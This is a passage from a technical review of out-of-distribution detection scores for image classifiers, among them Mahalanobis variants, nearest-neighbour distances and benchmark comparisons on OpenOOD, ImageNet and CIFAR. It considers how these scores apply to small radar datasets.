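The last row has about 250 images per class, as most MSTAR classes do. The two averages differ by only 27%, but the distance is a sum over 512 directions and varies little from image to image, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the training images would reject about 98% of new images from known classes. Real radar data could be worse, because near-duplicate images from neighbouring angles add less information than independent ones. The AUROC does not reveal this failure, because it compares new images from known classes with unknown images, and the inflation affects both.

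### Shrinkage, a diagonal covariance and fewer dimensions

Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

C_α = (1 − α) C + α (trace(C)/d) I

The average variance is trace(C)/d, so shrinkage moves every variance towards it. With α = 0.1, a direction with an estimated variance of zero gets a tenth of the average variance, which makes C_α invertible. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, the variances become 3.81 and 0.44, and the squared distances change from 1 and 16 to 1.05 and 9.1. Shrinkage thus gives low-variance directions less weight, including any of the kind Kamoi and Kobayashi found useful for detection. At α = 1, the score ranks images by ordinary Euclidean distance.

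*Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses shrinkage on image features and sets α with a formula by Ledoit and Wolf. The formula minimises the expected squared error of the covariance and uses only known images, so α doesn't have to be tuned on unknowns. However, this α may not be the best one for detection.

A diagonal covariance keeps the variance σ_j² of each feature and ignores the correlations:

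D_c(x) = Σ_j (h_j − μ_cj)²/σ_j²

Estimating only the diagonal of the covariance matrix takes 512 estimates for 512 features, compared with 131,328 for the full matrix. In the example with 105 images, the average for new images falls from 192 to 68, close to the training average of 61. However, the diagonal version misses unusual combinations of features. If two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) have true squared distances of 1.05 and 20, but the diagonal version gives 2 for both. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) estimates the same diagonal at each layer, but for a different distance.

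Talur and colleagues compared these estimators with five training examples per class. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 20 random draws of the training examples.

| Classes | Examples | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| 12 | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| 150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

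The choice between a diagonal and shrinkage made little difference, and the Ledoit–Wolf formula did about as well as the fixed α. Repairing the covariance mattered far more, especially with few classes. The Mahalanobis distance's lead over the energy score is less certain, because results for three to 12 classes varied by about three points or more between draws. These results come from text and a network pretrained on a huge amount of text, so radar features may behave differently. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also applied shrinkage, to features from a pretrained image network, and found that it had limited effect.

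Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions first, by keeping only the m directions with the most variance:

D_c(x) = Σ_{j ≤ m} l_j²/λ_j

With m = 20 directions fixed in advance, the 105 images would give averages of 19 for training images and 27 for new ones. *ReMaD* (2026) recommends this truncation because known images may occupy only a small part of the feature space, in which case the full distance magnifies noise in the rest. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, however, the directions that truncation drops were the ones that detected house numbers. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that lowering the dimension did not improve the distance on medical images. For a small radar dataset, shrinkage seems the safer default because it keeps some weight on every direction.

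Even with these remedies, the threshold should be set on images of the known classes that were not used to train the network or to fit the means and covariance. If the user can spare no images for this, cross-validation can help. The means and covariance are fitted on four fifths of the training images and used to score the remaining fifth, and this is repeated until every fifth has been scored. This removes the inflation gap, but the network was still trained on every image, so the distances may remain too small.

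### Relative distance

Ren and colleagues proposed a correction for near unknowns. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtract the squared distance D_0 to its mean:

S_rel(x) = −min_c (D_c(x) − D_0(x))

Directions in which all the classes look alike contribute about equally to D_c and D_0, so they cancel. On a WideResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 rose from 74.9% to 81.0%. With the two datasets swapped, it rose from 88.5% to 89.7%. On a pretrained vision transformer not trained on CIFAR-100, the gain was larger, from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the plain distance was slightly better, at 94.4% against 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that make the plain distance less reliable.

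The relative distance was also steadier during training. On a DNA-sequence benchmark, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1% as training accuracy rose from 89% to almost 100%, while the relative distance ended at 69.0%. A network can easily reach 100% training accuracy on a few hundred radar images, so the plain distance might get worse there too.

With few classes, though, the cancellation removes almost all of the distance. Suppose two classes have means (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each with variance 1 in both features. The overall variance of the first feature is 1 + 9 = 10. An image at (3, 4) has D_c = 16 and D_0 = 16.9, and an image at the class mean (3, 0) has D_c = 0 and D_0 = 0.9. Both have a relative distance of −0.9, so the displacement of 4 in the second feature has no effect.

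This happens in general because the overall covariance is C plus the spread of the class means, which covers at most K − 1 directions. Ren and colleagues divide both covariances by N, so the relative distance depends on h only through K − 1 weighted sums of the features. For a three-class ship classifier that is two numbers, about as many as the logits provide, so the relative distance mostly loses the ability to detect displacements in the null space. This limit follows from the formulas, but Ren and colleagues report no experiment on it.

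### Feature normalisation

Müller and Hein's correction divides every feature by its length before step 2, for training and new images alike:

ĥ = h/‖h‖

On the SwinV2-B, known and unknown images alike had large distances when their features were long and small distances when their features were short. Many unknown images had short features in this network, so the detector accepted them as known. Normalising the features lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also made the spreads of the classes more similar and brought the deviations closer to a Gaussian.

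Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 networks trained on ImageNet, and from 52.5% to 44.1% across eight trained on CIFAR-100. It did not help three of the ImageNet networks, including two vision transformers whose feature lengths already fitted the Gaussian model. The SwinV2-B was also tested on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as noise or a single colour. With the plain distance, more than 10% of the images were accepted as in-distribution in ten of the 17 tests. After normalisation, this happened in none of them.

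Normalisation could also help with radar images if the length of their feature vectors depends on echo strength or the amount of speckle, but Müller and Hein tested only photographs and synthetic patterns. A small dataset still needs shrinkage and a threshold set on held-out data, because normalising does not add images.

### MahaVar

Kim and Yoon start from the normalised distance and add the variance of the distances across classes:

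S_MahaVar(x) = −min_c D_c(x) + α Var_c[D_c(x)]

A known image tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. An unknown image is more often moderately far from every mean. If the squared distances to three classes are 40, 160 and 160 for a known image and 60, 100 and 110 for an unknown one, the variances are 3,200 and 467.

The gains over normalisation alone were small but consistent. The average AUROC rose from 87.8% to 88.6% on three ImageNet networks, from 82.8% to 83.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.8% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10. The variance was a poor score on its own, with an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet.

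The method is less attractive for a small sensor dataset because Kim and Yoon chose α on validation sets that include unknown images, and performance depends on that choice. The objection to Lee and colleagues' weights therefore applies here too. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 on a ResNet-50 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. A version that uses a ratio and needs no α did about as well on that network.

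They also tested no dataset with fewer than ten classes. The difference between two squared distances, D_1 − D_2, is a linear function of h, because the term hᵀC⁻¹h appears in both and cancels. The variance of the squared distances across K classes therefore depends on at most K − 1 weighted sums of the features, as the relative distance does. With two classes, the variance is (D_1 − D_2)²/4, which measures only how clearly the image belongs to one class rather than the other, much as the MSP does.

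## Measuring distance to the nearest training images

The Mahalanobis distance summarises the training images with one mean per class and a covariance matrix. The nearest-neighbour score instead keeps the feature vector of every training image and measures how far a new image's features lie from the closest ones, so it doesn't require estimating a covariance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this score for trained classifiers.

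### The procedure

1. Pass all the training images through the network, divide each feature by its length, and store the results, ĥ_i = h_i/‖h_i‖. These stored features form the feature bank.
2. Compute the normalised feature ĥ of the new image in the same way.
3. Compute the distance ‖ĥ − ĥ_i‖ to every stored feature and sort the distances.
4. Take the k-th smallest distance, r_k(x), and reverse its sign, so that familiar images score higher:

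   S_kNN(x) = −r_k(x)

5. Set the threshold so that it accepts a chosen share of known images, such as 95%.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at the 99th percentile of r_k over all features in the bank. The search for each image's neighbours must exclude the image itself. Otherwise every image would be its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, and with k = 1 the threshold would be zero.

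A threshold set this way will probably be too strict on a small radar dataset, because the nearest neighbour of a stored image is often the same vehicle seen from an adjacent angle. A new image may have no such near-duplicate in the bank. Held-out images of the known classes give a fairer threshold, as they do for the Mahalanobis distance.

### What normalisation discards

For two vectors u and v of length one, separated by an angle θ,

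‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos θ

The distance therefore depends only on the angle between the two features. It is 0.35 at 20 degrees, 1 at 60 degrees and 1.41 at 90 degrees. If the network ends with a ReLU, no activation is negative, so no two features can be more than 90 degrees apart.

Normalisation discards the feature's length, which partly determines the energy score. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* uses the length of a feature map alone as its score. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that their detector accepted nearly every unknown image without normalisation, and that normalising lowered its average FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 points, to 38.5%.

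Their explanation is that known images have longer features, and two long features can be far apart even when the angle between them is small. Suppose a known image and its nearest stored feature both have features of length 20, separated by 20 degrees. The distance between them is 6.9. An unknown image with a feature of length 5 may be only 5.6 from a stored feature of length 6, even though the angle between them is 60 degrees. The unknown image is closer before normalisation, but afterwards the distances are 0.35 for the known image and 1.00 for the unknown one. This explanation requires the bank to contain some short features, because an unknown image with a short feature is far from all the long ones.

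In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein halved the length of the unknown images' features, and the plain Mahalanobis distance then failed to detect any of them. Normalising feature length also strongly improved the detection of far unknowns in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024), which fits a density model to the features. Normalising may help less when unknown images have the longer features, because the extra length already increases their measured distance from the training data.

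### Choosing k

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and selected one for each dataset with a validation procedure.

| Known set | Images per class in the bank | k | k as a share of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| ImageNet | about 1,280 | 1,000 | 78% |
| ImageNet, random 1% sample | about 13 | 10 | 78% |

Both k and the ratio of k to class size vary across the datasets, so neither gives a fixed rule for choosing k on a new dataset. On a radar dataset with five classes of 50 images each, k = 50 would equal the number of images in a class, and k = 1,000 would exceed the total of 250 training images.

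When k is larger than the number of training images in a class, the score of an ordinary image from that class depends on how far away the next class is. For example, with 20 images per class and k = 25, at least five of the 25 nearest features must belong to other classes. Setting k = 1 is also a problem, because a single mislabelled or odd training image can make an unknown image look familiar.

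A small example with two unequal classes shows both failures. Each feature vector has two numbers, so after normalisation it is a point on a circle and can be described by its angle. Class A has six stored images, at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 degrees. Class B has three, two at 76 and 84 degrees and an outlier at 50 degrees. The table gives the angle between each of three new images and its k-th nearest stored feature.

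| k | Known image of class A, at 5° | Known image of class B, at 80° | Unknown image, at 48° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1° | 4° | 2° |
| 2 | 1° | 4° | 28° |
| 4 | 3° | 70° | 38° |
| 7 | 45° | 76° | 44° |

With k = 1, the unknown image scores as closer to the training images than the known image of class B does, because of the odd image at 50 degrees. With k = 2, both known images score as clearly closer than the unknown. Class B has fewer than four images, so with k = 4 the search for neighbours of its known image extends into class A, and that image scores as the farthest of the three. With k = 7, the unknown scores as closer than either known image.

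The smaller class fails first, and its images can be wrongly rejected even when k is below the class size, because its stored features are more thinly spread. The classes in the OpenSARShip data described earlier range from 139 to 5,303 images. If the features of each class evenly filled a five-dimensional region of the same size, the k-th neighbour would be about 2.1 times as far away in the smallest class as in the largest. The smallest class makes up less than 3% of the images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of known images overall could still reject every image in that class. Storing the same number of features from each class, or setting a separate threshold for each predicted class, would reduce the problem.

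*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) notes that earlier work mostly attributes poor detection under class imbalance to images of rare classes being mistaken for unknowns. The paper argues that detection also suffers because common and rare classes occupy decision regions of very different sizes.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) add class-specific terms to the distance to the k-th nearest training image. They add the k-th distance within the closest class and subtract the average k-th distance within the other classes, which penalises an image that is about equally close to several classes. They measure distances between logits rather than penultimate features, with k = 5 for handwritten digits and k = 10 for CIFAR-10.

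With an ordinary network trained on 500 digit images, the added terms lowered the average AUROC from 86% to 85%. With 5,000 digit images, they raised it from 92% to 94%, and with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, from 82% to 90%, about the same as the maximum logit's. This version is therefore promising for a few hundred images per class but unproven for a few dozen, and k still has to be smaller than the number of images in the smallest class.

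When the bank contains near-duplicates, the k nearest features may represent fewer than k distinct images. Rainey and colleagues rejected similar shares of radar images with k = 1 and k = 10, but their bank consisted of 10,000 noisy copies of fewer than 1,000 simulated images, so the tenth-nearest feature could still come from a copy of the same original as the nearest. With real radar images taken from closely spaced angles, three or five neighbours may all show nearly the same view of one vehicle. Sun and colleagues found that averaging the distances to the k nearest features performed about as well as using the k-th distance alone.

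### The effect of the training loss

Sun and colleagues write that the nearest-neighbour distance performs poorly on the features of a standard classifier. Their best results use a network trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels. The table compares this loss with ordinary cross-entropy for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

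| Unknown images | FPR95, cross-entropy | FPR95, contrastive | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 59.8 | 30.2 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| SUN (scenes) | 68.9 | 49.0 | 80.1 | 88.6 |
| Places (scenes) | 78.2 | 59.2 | 74.1 | 84.7 |
| Textures | 10.9 | 15.6 | 97.4 | 95.4 |
| Average | 54.7 | 38.5 | 84.4 | 90.9 |

Contrastive training greatly improved detection on three sets and worsened it on textures, which were already easy to detect. The loss may not account for the whole gain, because the contrastive network also classified more accurately (79.1% against 75.1%) and trained for 700 passes through the data. In the matching CIFAR-10 experiment, the contrastive network trained for 500 passes and the ordinary one for 100.

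On the same ImageNet network trained with cross-entropy, the nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 84.4% and the energy score had 86.2%. This comparison is more relevant for anyone who already has a trained classifier, because changing the loss means retraining it.

### Memory and search time

The bank stores one number per feature per image, usually in four bytes. For 2,000 images and 512 features, that is 2,000 × 512 × 4 bytes, or about 4 MB. All 1.28 million ImageNet training images, with 2,048 features each, take about 10.5 GB.

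A random sample of the bank often works nearly as well as the full bank. When Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet features (about 105 MB), the average FPR95 of the contrastive network rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. The network was still trained on all the images, so this result does not show that 13 training images per class are enough.

The search added about 3 milliseconds per image to the network's 7, and it added no measurable time with the 1% sample. Searching 2,000 stored features of 512 numbers each takes about a million multiplications, so neither time nor memory is a reason to avoid the score on a small sensor dataset.

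### Feature Bank Enhancement

An odd training image can distort the score even when k is above one. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reduce its influence by pulling extreme values in the bank towards the average. For each activation j, they compute the mean μ_j over the bank and the distance of every stored value from it. They set a limit d_j at the λ-th percentile of those distances, then move any stored value outside the range from μ_j − d_j to μ_j + d_j to the nearer end. Unlike ReAct, which clips the new image's activations, this method changes only the stored ones.

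Suppose μ_j = 0.5 and d_j = 0.3, and an extreme training image has a stored value of 1.4 for activation j. A new known image has the value 0.6 and an unknown one has 1.3. The stored value differs from the known image's by 0.8 and from the unknown image's by only 0.1. Clipping lowers the stored value to 0.8, which changes the differences to 0.2 and 0.5, so the known image is correctly the closer one in this activation.

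On ImageNet, with iNaturalist as the unknown set, Feature Bank Enhancement lowered the FPR95 of the plain nearest-neighbour score by 5.65 points, from about 30%. The paper's main results apply the method to NNGuide, which multiplies a logit-based score by similarity to the bank. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes NNGuide as taking the cosine between the new feature and each stored one, weighting it by the stored image's own logit-based score, and averaging the largest k products. This restores some of the magnitude information that normalisation removes. Feature Bank Enhancement lowered NNGuide's average FPR95 over five unknown sets from 27.9% to 25.3% and raised its AUROC from 92.9% to 93.7%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose by only 0.1 points.

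The gain depends on λ, because too low a value clips useful differences between images and too high a value leaves extreme differences in place.

The method could do harm when a class is rare, because it ignores the labels when computing μ_j and d_j. Suppose an activation is 1 for every image of a class that makes up 5% of the bank, and 0 for all other images. The mean μ_j is 0.05, and with λ = 90 the limit d_j is also 0.05, so the method changes the rare class's stored value from 1 to 0.10. New images of that class still have the value 1, so they look unfamiliar because of the activation that identifies their class. Computing the mean and the limit within each class would avoid this, but with 20 images per class the percentile would be imprecise.

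### Compared with the Mahalanobis distance

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour score assumes no shape for the classes. On the contrastive ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 38.5% for the nearest-neighbour score and 63.2% for a Mahalanobis score. They attribute the gap to the number of classes and the complexity of the data, which make it less plausible that the classes are Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the two error rates were much closer, at 11.1% and 16.5% respectively. *COMBOOD* (2026) also reports that nearest neighbours did better than the Mahalanobis distance on penultimate features, for both near and far unknowns.

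Because this method assumes no shape for a class, it needs enough stored images to capture that shape. In the earlier example of a class centred at (0, 0) with variances 4 and 0.25, the point (2, 0) is ordinary, but (0, 2) is four standard deviations from the centre. With thousands of stored features, (2, 0) has close neighbours and (0, 2) has none. With only three, at (−2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.6) and (4, −0.1), the nearest one is 1.80 away from (2, 0) and 1.43 away from (0, 2). If we ignore normalisation, the score would rank (0, 2) as more familiar than (2, 0).

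The theory behind the score has the same limitation. Sun and colleagues interpret r_k as an estimate of the density of known images around x:

p(x) ≈ k / (c · n · r_k^(m − 1))

Here n is the number of stored features, m is the number of values in each and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because features of length one lie on the surface of a sphere. The cited error bound has two terms, (k/n)^(1/(m − 1)) and √(1/k). Raising k reduces the second term, which represents random variation, but increases the first, which represents the loss of local detail.

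With 512 features, 250 images and k = 1, the first term is 0.99, and reducing it to 0.5 would take 2^511 images. The term is just as close to 1 for ImageNet, where the score still works, probably because real features vary mainly along far fewer directions. The bound therefore gives no assurance for a small radar or sonar dataset. If the classes there are roughly Gaussian, a Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage may make better use of a few hundred images, because it estimates the spread from all of them, while r_k depends on the few nearest.

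## How the scores rank on natural-image benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own scores, and the networks, unknown images and settings differ from paper to paper. A fair ranking requires testing every score under the same conditions, as Zhang and colleagues did for nearly 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5.

### The OpenOOD comparison

The suite has four known sets. ImageNet-1K is the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of 200 of its classes.

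| Known set | Network | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, three training runs | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, three training runs | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18, three training runs | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |
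| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, one pretrained network | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 photographs from 980 categories of a larger ImageNet collection. Zhang and colleagues left out some older test sets of resized photographs because visible artefacts made those images trivial to detect.

Each method's settings were tuned on a separate validation set of unknown images, whose classes do not appear in the test sets. This is stricter than tuning on the test images, but it still gives ReAct, ASH and the nearest-neighbour distance an advantage they would not have if an operator had no unknown images to tune on. On ImageNet, the validation images also come from the same source as OpenImage-O, one of the far test sets.

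The next table gives AUROCs in per cent. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation over the three training runs.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 90.13 ± 0.09 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy score | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 79.77 ± 0.61 | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 90.86 ± 0.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
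| ReAct | 87.11 ± 0.61 | 90.42 ± 1.41 | 80.39 ± 0.49 | 81.87 ± 0.98 | 92.31 ± 0.56 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 ± 1.04 | 78.49 ± 2.58 | 80.58 ± 0.66 | 82.38 ± 0.19 | 93.90 ± 0.27 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 89.72 ± 1.36 | 69.39 ± 1.39 | 61.93 ± 0.51 | 74.72 ± 0.26 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 92.96 ± 0.14 | 82.40 ± 0.17 | 81.57 ± 0.17 | 93.16 ± 0.22 | 71.10 | 90.18 |

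The ranking of the scores changes with the dataset. ASH is the best of the six on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour distance is the best on CIFAR-10 but does worse than the MSP against near unknowns on ImageNet-1K. ReAct beats the energy score by 4 points and the MSP by 8 against far unknowns on ImageNet-1K, but the MSP is slightly ahead of both against near unknowns on CIFAR-10.

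The plain Mahalanobis distance did worst on ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. On near unknowns for CIFAR-100, it reached only 58.69%, compared with 80.27% for the MSP and 80.91% for the energy score. The relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues reached 82.57% on ImageNet-200's near unknowns with the same networks, so the features are not the cause of the plain distance's poor results.

Lee and colleagues' multi-layer version did even worse than the penultimate features alone in all eight comparisons. On CIFAR-10's near unknowns, its AUROC was 60.43%. Lee and colleagues had found that extra layers helped, but they tested on far unknowns and tuned the layer weights. Adding early layers is therefore a risky default when the unknowns resemble the known classes.

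### Gaps and the spread between runs

On CIFAR-10's near unknowns, the MSP leads the energy score by 0.45 points, which is about the energy score's standard deviation, so their order could be chance. The MSP leads ReAct by 0.92 points, about one and a half times ReAct's standard deviation, but with only three runs this is weak evidence of a real difference. The Mahalanobis distance is 3.8 points below the MSP, but its results varied by 2.4 points.

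Other gaps are much larger than the spread. The nearest-neighbour distance beats the MSP by 2.6 points, about ten times the standard deviation of either, and ASH is nearly 13 points below the MSP. On ImageNet-200's near unknowns, the Mahalanobis distance trails the MSP by 21 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. The MSP's 0.84-point lead over the energy score there is also many times the spread, but it would hardly matter in practice.

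All the scores used the same trained networks, so a small gap between two scores could still be real if the same one was ahead in every run. The standard deviations for each score don't show whether it was.

The ImageNet-1K results come from one network, so they have no standard deviation. ReAct's lead of 8.4 points over the MSP on far unknowns is more than three times the largest standard deviation in the table, so it is unlikely to be due to random variation in training. The difference of 0.13 points between the MSP and the energy score on near unknowns is too small to show which is better.

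### The number of classes

Subtracting the MSP's AUROC from that of each other score, for far unknowns, makes the effect of the known set easier to see.

| Score | 10 classes | 100 classes | 200 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.7 | +4.2 |
| ReAct | −0.3 | +2.6 | +2.2 | +8.4 |
| ASH | −12.2 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +10.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −1.0 | −8.4 | −15.4 | −11.0 |
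| Nearest neighbours | +2.2 | +4.6 | +3.0 | +5.0 |

The first two columns are the best-controlled comparison, because they share the same architecture, training settings and four sets of unknowns. ReAct and ASH are worse than the MSP with ten classes but better with 100. This agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that the softmax works less well when many similar classes share the probability. However, CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many images per class, and accuracy on the known classes falls from 95.1% to 77.3%. Any of these changes could have contributed.

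The ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K benchmarks use the same out-of-distribution images but different networks. The gains from ReAct and ASH grow again from ImageNet-200 to ImageNet-1K, which could be due to the higher class count, the larger ResNet-50, or both.

ASH's failure on CIFAR-10 may also depend on the network. Zhao and colleagues found that ASH did slightly better than the energy score on a convolutional network trained on the same ten classes.

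### The choice of unknown images

Many of the standard "unknown" test images show a known class, although none should. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet. They found a known class in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scene photographs that the ReAct paper and many later papers use. The share was 41.6% for SSB-hard and 25.6% for textures, but only 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants.

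Some test categories overlap with ImageNet classes, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other test images also contain a known object. One shows a flying fox, an unknown animal, with oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the evaluation counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the flying fox as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the evaluation counted this as a correct rejection.

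Contamination limits how low a good detector's FPR95 can go. Suppose a detector rejects every truly unknown image in Places and treats known objects there as it would treat them in ImageNet. It would accept 95% of the 59.5% of Places images that contain known objects, so its measured FPR95 would be 57% even though it made no real mistakes.

Removing the contaminated images from the Places sample lowered the FPR95 of a vision transformer by 19.6 points with the MSP and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Species, a set of plant and animal photographs, it fell by 25.6 and 33.2 points respectively. Contamination had therefore hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

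NINCO was built as a replacement, and each of its 5,879 images was checked by eye. OpenOOD includes NINCO and the two cleanest older sets, but it also keeps SSB-hard and textures. *TriScore*, by Gursoy and Mansard, lists results on individual test sets for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, and these show how much the choice of test sets matters. Its averages match those in the OpenOOD table.

| Score | NINCO | SSB-hard | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Textures |
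|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.0 | 72.1 | 88.4 | 84.9 | 82.4 |
| Energy score | 79.7 | 72.1 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| ReAct | 81.7 | 73.0 | 96.3 | 91.9 | 92.8 |
| ASH | 83.5 | 72.9 | 97.1 | 93.3 | 96.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.6 | 62.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 97.1 |

The nearest-neighbour distance performs as well as the MSP on NINCO but 9.5 points worse on SSB-hard, so its poor average on near unknowns comes almost entirely from SSB-hard, which is contaminated with known objects. Contamination may be the cause, since a score loses AUROC when it correctly accepts those objects. SSB-hard may also contain unknown classes that are especially hard for this score. Only a test on a cleaned version of SSB-hard could distinguish between the two explanations.

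The average over the far datasets is just as sensitive to a single dataset. The nearest-neighbour distance beats the energy score by 0.7 points on this average, but it would be 3 points behind without the textures dataset.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein also tested simple synthetic images, of the kind a faulty camera might produce. Surprisingly many scores were poor at rejecting them, especially scores that did well on photographs, so a good result on photographs doesn't guarantee that a score will reject pure noise. They tested eleven scores on many networks and found that most had difficulty improving consistently on the MSP.

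### A new class or a new look

Unknown photographs often differ from known ones in style as well as in class. Wang and colleagues tested these changes separately in their comparison of out-of-distribution detection with open-set recognition. They tested changes of class with photographs from other ImageNet categories and of held-out bird species, and changes of style with ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known ImageNet classes) and ImageNet-C (corrupted ImageNet photographs). The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-50s, averaged over five runs.

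| Score | New ImageNet classes, easy | New ImageNet classes, hard | New bird species, hard | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.2 | 75.0 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 64.6 |
| Energy score | 79.8 | 75.0 | 79.1 | 87.0 | 68.1 |
| Energy score with ReAct | 79.8 | 75.0 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 66.9 |

The three scores are within half a point of each other when only the class changes. The new ImageNet classes come from the contaminated SSB collection, which could have reduced the differences, but the scores are similarly close on the bird species. The energy score does better than the other two when familiar objects look different.

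Whether a detector should react to a change in an image's appearance depends on the application. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test in which altered images of known classes counted as known. On ImageNet-1K, the MSP's AUROC against near unknowns fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods lost more than 10 points. Detectors that score well on a standard benchmark would therefore reject many known objects under new conditions. The classifier's own accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, so some of those rejections would have prevented errors.

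Wang and colleagues also ran held-out-class tests, the design most radar experiments use, on small images. In one, the network learned six CIFAR-10 classes and the other four were the unknowns. Averaged over four such tests, the AUROC was 88.9% for the MSP, 90.3% for the energy score and 90.1% for the energy score with ReAct. ASH with the maximum logit as the score reached only 85.1%.

### Architecture

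Gursoy and Mansard compared 15 existing scores on four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional, and ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers. Each AUROC in the table is the mean of the near and far averages. The GEN score is a generalised entropy computed from the class probabilities.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.6 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 81.5 |
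| GEN | 83.3 | 92.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| Energy score | 82.7 | 92.1 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| ReAct | 85.5 | 83.6 | 77.5 | 81.9 |
| SCALE | 88.9 | 91.1 | 67.0 | 70.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.6 | 90.3 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| ViM | 82.4 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 84.2 |

SCALE is the best of all 15 scores on ResNet-50 but the worst in this table on both transformers. Activation shaping also did poorly on RegNet, a convolutional network, where ReAct was 8.5 points worse than the energy score and ASH reached only 76.4%, well below the MSP. A convolutional architecture is therefore not enough to justify using ReAct or ASH.

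Averaged over the four networks, the MSP (82.3%) did slightly better than ReAct (82.1%) and clearly better than the energy score (80.7%) and SCALE (79.4%). GEN and ViM did better than the MSP with every network. CADRef had the highest average, 87.1%. It measures how a feature differs from the features of its predicted class, relative to the classifier's weights. The comparison did not include a Mahalanobis distance.

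Gursoy and Mansard's own score combines the energy with two tests of how stable the prediction is. It averaged 82.7%, below seven of the existing scores. They designed it for images altered to mislead the classifier, and on those images it had the highest average AUROC on all four networks.

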